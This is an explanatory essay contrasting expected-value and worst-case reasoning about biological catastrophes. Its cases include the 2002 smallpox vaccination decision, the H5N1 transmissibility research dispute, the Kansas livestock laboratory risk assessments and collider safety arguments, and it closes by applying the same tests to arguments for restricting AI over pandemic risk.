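# Expected-value arguments and worst-case arguments about biological catastrophe, from bioterrorism to AI

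## What is the difference between weighing a small probability and acting on a possibility?

Smallpox is a contagious viral disease that kills about three in ten people who catch it. The United States stopped routine vaccination in 1972, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, though laboratories kept samples of the virus. After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax attacks in the autumn of 2001, American officials feared that a hostile government or a terrorist group might use the virus as a weapon. A vaccine existed, but it would kill a few of the people who took it. President George W. Bush had to decide whom to vaccinate against an attack that might never come. He acknowledged in the White House's *President Delivers Remarks on Smallpox* (2002) that his government had no information that an attack was imminent.

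Two very different arguments about that decision appeared in early 2003. In *A Model for a Smallpox-Vaccination Policy*, Bozzette, Boer and colleagues (2003) simulated several kinds of attack, using parameters from outbreaks in Europe and North America since the Second World War, and compared the deaths that vaccination would prevent with the deaths it would cause. They estimated that vaccinating health care workers in advance would kill about 25 people nationwide, and that vaccinating the public as well would kill 482. Whether either programme would save lives on balance depended on how likely an attack was. Vaccinating health care workers would do so if the probability of a severe attack on an airport exceeded 0.002, or 1 in 500. For the public, the probability would have to be much higher.

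Jonathan Friedman, who directed the Washington office of a homeland-security consulting firm, wanted mass vaccination of the public. Writing in National Review (2003), he estimated that the vaccine would kill one or two people per million, or 290 to 580 in a country of about 290 million. He and the modellers roughly agreed on the number of deaths, but they disagreed about what to do with the likelihood of an attack. Friedman thought it was a fatal mistake to ask how likely an attack was, because any estimate would rest on partial and sometimes unreliable information, and the attacks of September 2001 had also looked highly unlikely beforehand. He argued that we could know an attack would kill tens of thousands, and that "we should assume the worst and prepare accordingly."

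Suppose an intelligence agency had then shown that an attack was a hundred times less likely than anyone had feared. Bozzette and colleagues would have had to compare that probability with their 1 in 500, and might well have changed their advice. Friedman's argument didn't include a probability that the finding could change. He cited evidence that al-Qaeda was interested in biological weapons to establish that an attack could happen, but declined to use it to estimate how likely one was.

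### Probability, expected value, hazard and risk

A probability is a number between 0 (impossible) and 1 (certain) that expresses how likely an event is. It may come from a count, as when an insurer divides last year's house fires by the number of houses. It may also express somebody's degree of belief about an event that has no such record. The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), where p(x) is the probability of an outcome and u(x) its value, a choice with three possible outcomes is worth

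p(x₁) · u(x₁) + p(x₂) · u(x₂) + p(x₃) · u(x₃).

For a single disaster that either happens or does not, the expected loss is its probability multiplied by the loss it would cause. A 1 in 100 chance of 1,000 deaths is an expected loss of ten deaths. The actual toll will be either 1,000 or zero, and ten is the average over many such gambles. An analyst compares this average with the cost of a precaution.

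An *expected-value argument* weighs outcomes in this way and supports action when the expected loss avoided exceeds the cost. A *possibility argument*, which the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls a "mere possibility argument", is based on the fact that an outcome could happen, however unlikely. His article on nanotechnology, *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), reduces it to three lines: A can lead to B, B should not come about, and so A should not come about. He thinks some arguments of this form are perfectly reasonable. In Friedman's case, A is leaving the public unvaccinated, and B is a smallpox epidemic that the country cannot contain.

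A hazard is something that could cause harm. Risk also includes how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Since the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, many professional analysts have defined risk as the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. Smallpox virus in a laboratory freezer is a hazard, and the risk it poses depends on who can get at the freezer, whether they would want to release the virus, and how many people around them are immune.

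The difference affects how one responds to a danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a factory that works with inflammable materials. Its managers can remove the hazard by switching to materials that do not burn, or they can reduce the risk by isolating sources of ignition and installing extinguishers. Engineers have a good reason to prefer removal, because while the hazard remains, an unforeseen chain of events can still set it off. This reasoning requires no estimate of probability, which may be why people who think mainly about hazards so readily argue from possibility alone. But someone can list many hazards accurately and still not know how large the risk is.

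### When nobody can measure the probability

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight gave the word "risk" another meaning, which still causes confusion. He reserved "risk" for uncertainty we can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind we cannot. Measurement requires comparable cases. A fire insurer can group thousands of similar houses and learn how often they burn, but someone facing a nearly unique situation has no such group to consult.

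The problem is acute for biological weapons because there have been few past attacks from which to calculate a frequency. The possible losses are also so large that even a very small probability, if real, may justify an expensive precaution.

Knight's distinction between risk, where probabilities can be measured, and uncertainty, where they can't, does not neatly separate the uses of expected-value arguments from those of possibility arguments. Knight held that when a person faces a single case, it makes no difference to conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable. The person forms an opinion, expresses it as so many successes in so many trials, and treats it like any other probability. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that almost every real decision is made under uncertainty, because people hardly ever know a probability exactly outside textbook cases with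 fair dice and coins. Even when an expert gives a precise figure, a sensible decision-maker allows for the chance that the expert is wrong. *Possibilistic thinking*, a proposal for reasoning about extreme events, starts from the observation that large disasters yield no meaningful distribution of cases, but it still recommends taking likelihood into account while concentrating on consequences.

An analyst with too little data to defend a single probability may still be able to defend a range, which is sometimes enough to weigh the risk.

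### An invented example

The figures here are made up, and chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A government can buy a precaution for $1 billion a year. It protects against a catastrophe that would kill a million people, and the government values the prevention of each death at $10 million. The loss at stake is therefore

1,000,000 × $10 million = $10 trillion.

Write Δp for the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of the catastrophe in any one year. The expected benefit is Δp × $10 trillion, and it equals the cost when

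Δp = $1 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 1/10,000.

This is the *break-even probability*: the reduction in probability at which a precaution's expected benefit equals its cost.

| Reduction in annual probability | Expected benefit per year | Verdict by expected value | Verdict by possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | Buy | Buy |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | Break-even | Buy |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | Do not buy | Buy |
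| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 million | Do not buy | Buy |

The last column is the same in every row. Someone can argue that the catastrophe could happen and must not happen, so the government should buy, without looking at the second column.

The break-even figure is a *reduction* in probability, not the probability of the catastrophe itself. Suppose the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. A precaution that would prevent half of such catastrophes lowers the probability by 1 in 2,000, which is worth $5 billion a year. A precaution that would prevent only one in twenty lowers it by 1 in 20,000, which is worth $500 million, so the government should turn it down even though the danger is the same. If the annual probability is only 1 in a million, even a perfect precaution would not be worth this price, because it could lower the probability by only 1 in a million.

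In the same example, the analyst may not need an exact estimate. If the analyst is confident only that the reduction lies between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 500, the precaution passes at both ends of the range, which is enough to justify it. If the range runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, it includes the break-even point, and the analyst will have to narrow it or admit that the calculation does not settle the matter.

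### The hundredfold test

A simple way to tell the two kinds of argument apart is to cut the probability a hundredfold and see whether the conclusion changes. In the invented example, the reduction in risk would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, so the government would be paying $1 billion for an expected benefit of $100 million. Anyone who had recommended the precaution for its expected value would have to withdraw the recommendation, but someone who had recommended it because the catastrophe is possible would have no reason to, since it is still possible. A conclusion is *probability-insensitive* if it holds at any probability above zero.

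Cutting the probability only once can mislead, because an expected-value argument may survive the cut too. If the precaution had lowered the annual probability by 1 in 50, a hundredfold cut would leave 1 in 5,000, which is still twice the break-even figure. A second hundredfold cut, to 1 in 500,000, would defeat the argument. When a conclusion survives a cut, then, one has to ask why. Someone weighing probabilities can say roughly how low the number would have to go before they changed their mind, but for someone arguing from possibility there is no such number.

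### Why the wording is a poor guide

Whether an argument uses words like "could" and "possible" or gives percentages does not reliably show which kind of argument it is. In his speech of December 2002, Bush called it prudent to prepare for the possibility that terrorists would use disease as a weapon, which sounds like Friedman. Yet in the same speech he ordered vaccination for military personnel and others serving in high-risk parts of the world, offered it to medical and emergency workers who volunteered, and declined to recommend it for everybody else. He cited the current level of threat and the health risks of the vaccine, so on the question of the general public, at least, he was weighing a likelihood against a harm, though he gave no number for either. He also wanted preparations to continue in case a broader programme became necessary.

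Everyday warnings often rest on an unstated probability. Hansson imagines someone telling a friend to stop smoking because cigarettes can kill. The friend replies that newspapers report the same of eggs, meat and milk, and nobody can give up everything. The first speaker then states the very large probability behind the word "can", which is that about half of smokers die prematurely because of smoking, and adds that the dangers of the foods are quite uncertain.

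People also sometimes state a probability and then disregard it. The best-known example is Vice President Dick Cheney's response to a November 2001 briefing about a meeting between Osama bin Laden and Pakistani nuclear scientists. According to the account that the journalist Ron Suskind later read out on PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney said that the government had to treat even a 1 per cent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear bomb "as a certainty, in terms of our response".

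In the invented example, removing a 1 per cent chance of a $10 trillion loss is worth $100 billion if we weigh the probability, but the full $10 trillion if we treat the loss as certain. Both ways of reasoning approve a precaution that costs $1 billion, which is why they are easy to confuse, but they give different answers for any precaution that costs between $100 billion and $10 trillion. Jeremy Waldron, reviewing Cass Sunstein's book *Worst-Case Scenarios* for the London Review of Books in 2008, reports Sunstein's closely related complaint that the doctrine leaves out too many of the response's possible downsides, including the new dangers it may create.

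Acting on a low probability is not in itself a mistake. The probability that justifies action is sometimes below 1 per cent, as ABC News' *Cheney's One Percent Doctrine* pointed out. The break-even probability is 0.01 per cent in the invented example, and Bozzette and colleagues put it at 0.2 per cent for vaccinating health care workers against a severe airport attack.

### Threshold arguments

Read literally, Cheney set the threshold for action at a 1 per cent chance. Waldron reads him more loosely, as demanding action on the smallest significant chance. The literal version is an example of a third form, the *threshold argument*, which holds that action is required once a danger passes a stated level, or once one can no longer rule out that it has.

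A threshold can rest on expected value, as the 1 in 500 for health care workers does. The reasoning is roughly that the vaccine would cause 25 deaths, so at a probability of 0.002, prior vaccination would have to save about 12,500 lives in such an attack (25 / 0.002) to break even. If the vaccine were half as dangerous, the threshold would fall to about 1 in 1,000.

A threshold can also rest on reasoning much closer to a possibility argument. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces one family of thresholds to the prohibitions on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which are based on the view that some risks are intolerable in themselves and call for a ban rather than management. Someone who holds this view would not move the threshold because the precaution had become more expensive or the catastrophe less likely.

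The "no longer rule out" wording, now important in AI, is harder to classify as an expected-value or worst-case argument. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), several developers report that their evaluations no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse. A developer may have chosen such a threshold because the expected loss beyond it would exceed the cost of safeguards, or because any chance of the loss seemed unacceptable. One can tell these cases apart by applying the hundredfold test to the choice of threshold, asking whether the developer would still have chosen it if a catastrophe beyond it were a hundred times less likely than they supposed.

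## How does an expected-value argument about a rare catastrophe work, and where does it break?

To turn the invented example into a general formula, write p₀ for the probability of the catastrophe without the precaution, p₁ for the probability with it, L for the loss and C for the cost. The precaution's net value is then

(p₀ − p₁) × L − C.

The difference p₀ − p₁ is the Δp of that example.

People often multiply the loss by p₀ instead, which credits the precaution with removing the whole danger. Suppose that natural influenza pandemics arrive about once in 30 years, or a little over 3% a year, that one laboratory's experiments add another 0.01% a year, and that a pandemic kills 20 million people. Closing the laboratory would save 0.01% × 20 million, or 2,000 lives a year on average. Someone who multiplied the 20 million by the full annual chance of a pandemic would claim about 670,000 lives.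 That is more than 300 times too high, because closing a laboratory does nothing about viruses that reach people from birds or pigs. The mistake is easy to miss when somebody gives one probability for a catastrophe without saying how much of it the proposed measure would remove.

### The dispute over transmissible influenza

H5N1 is a bird influenza virus that seldom infects people but has killed about 60% of those with confirmed infections. Research groups in the Netherlands and the United States adapted it to spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for people in influenza research. They wanted to know whether the virus could change similarly in nature and start a pandemic. Critics feared that the altered virus would start one by infecting a laboratory worker. In 2014 the US government paused new funding for such work on influenza and two coronaviruses while it considered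 the risks.

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, published in mBio in 2014, the American public-health researchers Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby defended the pause and estimated the yearly risk from one laboratory. American laboratories that handle the most tightly regulated pathogens had reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, over 2,044 laboratory-years, a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory-year. One simulation put the chance that an infected worker would start an outbreak nobody could stop at 10% to 20%, and simpler models put it anywhere from 5% to 60%. Multiplying the infection rate by the chance of such an outbreak gave a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

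Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's 7 billion people, the same share as in past pandemics, and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. They first published a toll of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, which did not match these inputs, then corrected it to between 20 million and 1.6 billion in *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015). The expected toll is then 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does the work.

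The top of that range is 800 times the bottom, mostly because nobody knows how lethal an altered virus would be in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby presented the calculation as an illustration for others to challenge, and they listed reasons why it might be too high or too low. For example, it might be too high because many of the laboratories concerned had better protection than ordinary level 3, or too low because the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other containment levels, which made the accident rate look lower than it was.

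The virologist Ron Fouchier led the Dutch group at Erasmus MC, a medical centre in Rotterdam. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, published in January 2015, he used the same method with different factors. None of the recorded infections involved a virus, so he put the rate below 1 in 70,000 a year for each person with access to such laboratories. He cut this tenfold for his own laboratory's precautions, which included airtight cabinets, extensive training and a rule that staff handle animals in pairs. He then cut the result by 65% because his staff had received an H5N1 vaccine, and cut the remainder by 80% because anyone exposed would take an antiviral drug. That left less than 1 in 10 million per person per year, or less than 1 in a million per year for a laboratory with ten people.

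To estimate the chance of spread, he again started from 5% to 60%. He divided by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would shed less virus, and by another 100 because quarantine would cut the worker's contacts over five days from about 100 to at most one, a partner. Finally, he halved the result because a virus adapted to ferrets should spread less well among people. On these figures, an infection would spread beyond the worker less than once in 33 billion years, several times the age of the Earth.

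| Factor | Estimate of December 2014 | Reply of January 2015 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection of a worker, per laboratory-year | 1 in 500 | Below 1 in 1 million | 2,000-fold |
| Chance that the infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% | 20,000-fold |
| Both together, per laboratory-year | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion | 40-million-fold |

The disagreement therefore comes more from the chance of spread than from the accident rate, and the two divisions by 100 account for most of the gap in the chance of spread. Both divisions depend on somebody noticing the infection. A worker who doesn't know he is infected takes no drug and goes home to his family. If one infection in ten went unnoticed, and such an infection had a 5% chance of spreading, the overall chance of spread would be at least 0.5%, or 2,000 times Fouchier's lower figure, even if quarantine worked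 perfectly in the other nine cases.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, made this objection and several others. They called the tenfold reduction for safety measures and the hundredfold reduction for quarantine arbitrary. They took clinical data to suggest that vaccination and drugs together would make a worker five to eight times less infectious, even if everything went as planned. They also thought Fouchier had counted some protections twice, since many of the workers behind the 0.2% figure already had vaccines and prompt treatment. A record of no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with any rate from zero to 3 in 2,044, or 0.15%, which is hardly better than the figure he wanted to replace.

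They also pointed to three recent accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In each, staff had moved dangerous material out of high containment because they wrongly believed it was harmless or uncontaminated. A laboratory's cabinets and quarantine rules do not protect people in the building that receives such material. Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, answered that none of those accidents had infected anyone. He conceded that his factor of ten was an assumption that needed further analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the viruses under study, and that biosafety measures could not stop a person from deliberately removing a virus.

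### Changing one factor at a time

Lynn Klotz, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, tried accepting the accident rate that he thought much too low. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, took 1 in a million per laboratory-year and supposed that 30 laboratories did the work for ten years. The chance of at least one infection is

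E = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003.

He then put the chance of spread at 10% and the deaths in a pandemic at 140 million. The expected toll is 4,200 deaths, or 14 a year for each laboratory. He wrote that no board that reviews research on human subjects would approve a project with 14 potential deaths a year.

Fouchier objected that only a little over a handful of laboratories did such work, and that Klotz had given no reason for the 10%. The number of laboratories matters for the total, and *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts 14 of them as of 2017. But it barely affects the toll per laboratory, because Klotz multiplied by 30 and later divided by 30. The toll per laboratory depends heavily on the 10%. Replacing it with Fouchier's own rounded figure of 1 in 100,000 reduces the 14 deaths a year to 0.0014, or one death in about 700 years.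 The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how often a laboratory infection goes unnoticed and how far it spreads before anyone finds out.

After the pause began, the National Institutes of Health hired a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits of the research (Ritterson and Casagrande 2017, *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*). *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that the firm put the annual probability that an accident in this kind of research in the United States would cause a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. This estimate covers the whole country, so it implies a lower risk per laboratory than Lipsitch and Inglesby's range for a single laboratory. But even its lower end is hundreds of thousands of times Fouchier's upper figure for Rotterdam, and there are far too few laboratories to explain that difference.

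Besides the probability, the net value depends on C, the cost of stopping the experiments, which includes losing what they would have taught. Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that the experiments should be compared with what the same money would achieve in other influenza research, since halting one line of work frees its budget for another. They also objected to using an assumption on one side of the calculation and dropping it on the other. If ferret-adapted viruses are mostly harmless to people, the danger is lower, but the experiments are also less useful for identifying which wild viruses threaten people. In their invented case, one altered strain in four is dangerous. The risk falls to a quarter of their estimate, but they wrote in their reply that health officials who rely on the experiments for warning signs would then be tracking the wrong virus three times out of four.

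### The livestock laboratory in Kansas

Opposing sides produced the two extreme estimates in the influenza dispute, but in a Kansas case the Department of Homeland Security produced both extremes itself within two years. The department planned the National Bio- and Agro-Defense Facility (NBAF) in Manhattan, Kansas, for research on livestock diseases, including foot-and-mouth disease. The data and methods in its 2010 assessment implied a chance of about 70% that foot-and-mouth virus would escape and cause an outbreak during the laboratory's 50-year life. Government Executive's *Panel* (2010) put the economic damage at $9 billion to $50 billion, so the expected loss was between $6 billion and $35 billion. KBIA (2012) reported that Congress required a new assessment before it would release more money for the building.

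The new assessment in 2012 put the chance of an accidental release over 50 years at about 0.11%, or 1 in 46,000 a year. Assuming the same damage, the expected loss would fall to between $10 million and $55 million. A $200 million extra safety system might have been a bargain under the first estimate, but under the second it would have cost more than the expected loss it prevented, even if it had removed all of the risk.

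The National Research Council, which advises the US government on scientific questions, thought both assessments understated the danger. Its committee warned in 2010 that the risks and costs could be significantly higher than the department's figures. Its *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) called the second attempt a substantial improvement in method and allowed that a more advanced building design might explain part of the fall. But it attributed the extremely low probabilities to over-optimistic assumptions. The assessors had assumed, with little justification, that in at least one chain of events the staff would make several times fewer errors than similarly skilled workers in similar facilities. They had also treated all events as independent. If a power cut can disable both an air filter and the alarm that reports its failure, multiplying the two failure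 rates gives far too low a probability that both will fail.

Errors of this kind compound. If three inputs in a product are each ten times too low, the answer is a thousand times too low. Any estimate that multiplies many factors is exposed to this, including estimates of AI-enabled attacks.

The committee also found that the assessors had erred in the other direction by overestimating the danger from earthquakes and tornadoes, partly because they ignored how strong the building would be. They ranked natural hazards as about 20 times more likely than operational failures to release the virus, whereas the 2010 assessment had identified human error as the main cause. A manager who believed the 2012 ranking would spend money on walls when training might have lowered the probability further. So an assessment can be misleading about Δp, which is used to choose between precautions, even when the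 errors in the total partly cancel.

### When the argument behind a number is wrong

Both the Rotterdam figure and the second Kansas figure come at the end of a long chain of reasoning, and the chance of a mistake somewhere in the chain may be much larger than the probability at the end of it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this worry into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument for its improbability is sound. Then

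P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A).

Here P(X | A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the only term an expert's calculation can provide. P(¬A) is the probability that the argument is unsound, and P(X | ¬A) is the probability of catastrophe in that case.

Suppose a report estimates the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its reasoning looks very solid, so we give it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, we put the chance of the catastrophe at one in a thousand. The chance that the reasoning is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Making the report's calculation more exact would not help, because even if the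 report's figure were one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million.

One in a thousand is at the low end of a statistical estimate cited by Ord and colleagues, that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They explain that an argument's underlying theory can be inadequate, its model can omit something important, or its calculation can contain a mistake, as Lipsitch and Inglesby's death toll did. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model omitted a reaction that supplied most of the energy. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15.

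If an argument that puts a risk at one in a billion is flawed, the true probability could be much higher but only slightly lower, because the estimate is already close to zero. For an estimate in the middle of the scale, a flaw could just as well mean that the true probability is lower. Correcting for possible flaws therefore matters little for ordinary risks, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%. It barely changes Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures but greatly raises Fouchier's. Suppose his argument has a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that if it is flawed, Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure applies, 0.01% per laboratory-year. The probability of a pandemic becomes about 1 in 10 million a year, more than 3,000 times his upper figure.

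The weak point of the formula is P(X | ¬A), the probability of a catastrophe given that the best argument about it has failed. Ord and colleagues admit that there is very little basis for estimating it. A rival estimate was available in the influenza case, but often there is none. A critic who says only that the experts might be wrong, without setting an upper limit on this probability, is again arguing from mere possibility. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that a falling pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel. Their method therefore requires a specific reason to think that acting is more dangerous than not acting. Accidents in high-containment laboratories provide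 such a reason.

### The collider case

Ord and colleagues work through an example from particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, some people feared it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert ordinary matter into more of its own kind until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have been producing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or stars. One influential analysis used this evidence to put the probability of disaster below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

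That analysis needed about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the analysis would have a 0.3% chance of containing an error, more than a million times the probability it arrived at. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument. The Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to observe that it had been destroyed. They repaired the argument and reached an even lower figure, under one in a trillion a year, but by then the collider had been running for five years on the basis of the faulty argument.

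Safety analysts for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, made a stronger case by combining three arguments that it would not produce a dangerous black hole. They argued that any such black hole would decay at once, that one which did not decay would probably behave in ways that cosmic-ray evidence already rules out as dangerous, and that white dwarfs and neutron stars would not have survived if the remaining cases were a threat. Each argument covers some of the cases left open if another fails. This is the remedy recommended by Ord and colleagues, who still wanted more work. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound, the chance of disaster given an unsound case would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no argument that it was. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*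 (2017) records that one of the CERN analysts, Michelangelo Mangano, nevertheless spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. No human argument is reliable enough to support a probability that small.

### Who decided that the probability was low enough?

Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, had a different complaint about the Brookhaven assessments. He asked how anyone had decided which probability was acceptable. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2002), he multiplied the same upper limit, 2 in 100 million over the collider's planned ten years, by the world's population of 6 billion and got 120 expected deaths. He thought the experiment would clearly never have been allowed if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The leader of the panel that produced the limit called this multiplication "absurd".

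Kent stressed that a limit of this kind is only an upper bound, and that the true probability could be zero. But someone who offers the limit alone as reassurance must be willing to go ahead even if the true probability is that high. The physicists had not reasoned this way. The panel wrote that running the collider for 500 million years would be safe, although its own limit adds up to a probability of about one over that period. Another group called limits as weak as 1 in 5,000 a comfortable margin of error. That group withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it, but as far as he knew, nobody at Brookhaven sought new authorisation based on the revised paper.

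Kent was troubled that physicists and administrators with a stake in the experiment had judged the numbers by how small they looked, without any standard agreed beforehand. He proposed taking a standard from other fields. British rules for radioactive waste allowed at most a 1 in a million annual chance of an event that would typically kill about five people. Scaled up to the whole of humanity, that limit becomes a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, and far less if one counts the generations who would never live. He accepted that a full analysis would also weigh the experiment's benefits, though its defenders should then say that the benefits justify the risk rather than call the risk negligible.

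Kent also rejected the idea that a new danger is acceptable if nature poses a larger one. Fouchier later came close to this reasoning when he noted that natural pandemics occur about every 30 years, so the next one is much more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. That may well be true, but a pause in research cannot prevent natural pandemics, so their probability cancels out in p₀ − p₁.

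Ord's formula makes Kent's limit very hard to meet. If safety arguments fail once in a thousand times, no single argument can certify a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ unless the chance of disaster after it fails is below one in a trillion. If the loss is large enough, an expected-value argument will rule out almost anything with an imaginable route to catastrophe, however small the best estimate of its probability. It then works like a possibility argument. Philosophers call the extreme version Pascal's mugging. Kent doubted that a strict policy would bring science to a halt. He thought that in the Brookhaven case, more theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments could have tightened the limits on the risk a great deal.

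### What an explicit number still gives

These problems are not a reason to stop estimating. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that risk managers routinely have to use imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. An explicit estimate also gives opponents something specific to dispute. Within about four months of the first calculation in *mBio*, Fouchier had named the factors he rejected in it, his critics had named the ones they rejected in his own calculation, and he had conceded that one of his was an assumption. Friedman argued for vaccinating the whole country against smallpox but declined to say how likely an attack was, so opponents had no estimate to dispute.

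The benefit depends on publishing the factors along with the result. In the Kansas case, the National Research Council often could not check the department's results because the assessors had presented their methods and data unevenly or poorly. The influenza estimates were no more certain, but any reader could redo them with a calculator. The reader could then see that better records of unnoticed infections would do more to settle the dispute than a more precise accident rate.

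## When is the mere possibility of catastrophe a good reason to act?

The influenza researchers could start from an accident record, but a technology that nobody has built has no such record, and sometimes nobody knows whether it will work. Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, was in this position when Hansson wrote about it. Critics feared implants that would control people's minds. Enthusiasts promised cheap solar energy and tiny devices that would attack cancer cells from the bloodstream. Nobody could put a meaningful probability on any of this, so both camps argued from what was possible.

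Hansson gives the possibility argument two forms. The negative form, which Friedman used about smallpox, is that A should not come about because it can lead to B, which would be bad. The positive form is that A should come about because it can lead to B, which should come about. For example, developing nanotechnology could lead to mind control, which is an argument for stopping, but it could also lead to a device that clears blocked arteries, which is an argument for going ahead. These conclusions contradict each other even though all the premises may be true, so having this form is not enough to make an argument good. Hansson noticed that each camp clearly saw the uncertainty in the other's predictions but played it down in its own.

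### The pistol in the arms factory

Sometimes a mere possibility is enough to decide what to do. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a pistol that workers have just finished, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Somebody tells him not to, because it could be loaded. Hansson thinks the visitor should heed the warning, even though there is no reason to believe the pistol is loaded.

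The visitor gains nothing by pulling the trigger, so he loses nothing by putting the pistol down. C is therefore zero in the formula for a precaution's net value, and any reduction in the probability of his death makes the result positive. The advice stays the same however small the probability of death, as long as it is above zero, because the break-even probability is zero. Someone who weighs probabilities and someone who argues from possibility will therefore agree about the pistol, and neither needs to estimate the probability that it would kill him.

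The warning also depends on some knowledge of pistols. It deserves attention, unlike the same warning about a banana, because people load pistols and a loaded one fires when somebody pulls the trigger.

Hansson contrasts the pistol with a proposal to stop research on nanodevices that would carry drugs to a particular organ. The argument for stopping is that the devices could be severely toxic in a way that doctors would discover only after years of use. He finds this much less persuasive, because the devices could also cure diseases better than existing treatments do, whereas the visitor to the factory had nothing comparable to lose.

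### Two tests for a flood of possibilities

Hansson's main objection to possibility arguments is that people can construct an unlimited number of them. Almost anything we do could set off a social conflict that ends in war, and so could doing nothing. He treats such dangers as background uncertainty and would leave them out of most decisions unless there is reason to find them more credible for one option than for another. One way to check is to see whether the same argument works equally well against other technologies.

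Because there are so many possibilities, people may consider only those someone happened to mention, or pick those that suit a view they already hold. Hansson designed two tests to counter both mistakes, and each requires searching for a rival possibility.

In the test of *alternative effects*, the rival is an opposite effect of the same action. Suppose that action A could have a bad effect, B, and also a good effect, B′. The argument against A fails if B′ is at least as plausible as B and bringing about B′ is at least as urgent as preventing B. If the two are equally urgent, we have no argument either way, but if bringing about B′ is more urgent, we have an argument for A.

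Hansson tries this test on the fear that armies will use insect-sized flying robots to attack people. Governments could equally use such robots to gather intelligence about one another, which could help keep the peace if reliable intelligence makes war less likely. A critic might answer that terrorists could use the robots too, and a defender might reply that the robots would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson doesn't settle the dispute. He values the test because it makes people examine their assumptions, such as the belief that better weapons make wars more likely or more destructive.

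Under the test of *alternative causes*, an argument against an action fails if a similar and equally serious harm is at least as plausible without the action as the feared harm is with it. For example, some people opposed nanotechnology because it could widen the gap between those who have access to it and those who do not. But such gaps already exist in sanitation, medicine and computing, and any useful new technology could create another, including one funded in place of nanotechnology. The "nano divide" is therefore no reason to single out nanotechnology.

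### AI, vaccines and attacks without AI

In the argument that governments should restrict AI because it could help someone cause a pandemic, A is leaving AI unrestricted and B is a pandemic that someone causes with AI's help.

For the test of alternative effects, an obvious alternative to B is that researchers use unrestricted AI to develop a vaccine that stops a pandemic. If nobody can say which is more plausible, and stopping one pandemic matters as much as preventing another, the argument for restriction fails even though B remains possible.

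Someone who argues from the mere possibility of an attack might reply that a catastrophic attack is more plausible than a vaccine that prevents a catastrophe, because an attacker has to succeed only once, whereas a vaccine has to pass its trials and reach billions of people before the disease does. An opponent could answer that natural influenza pandemics arrive about every 30 years whether or not anyone attacks, so a better way of making vaccines is almost certain to be useful eventually. Both replies may be right, but they are arguments about likelihood, not possibility alone.

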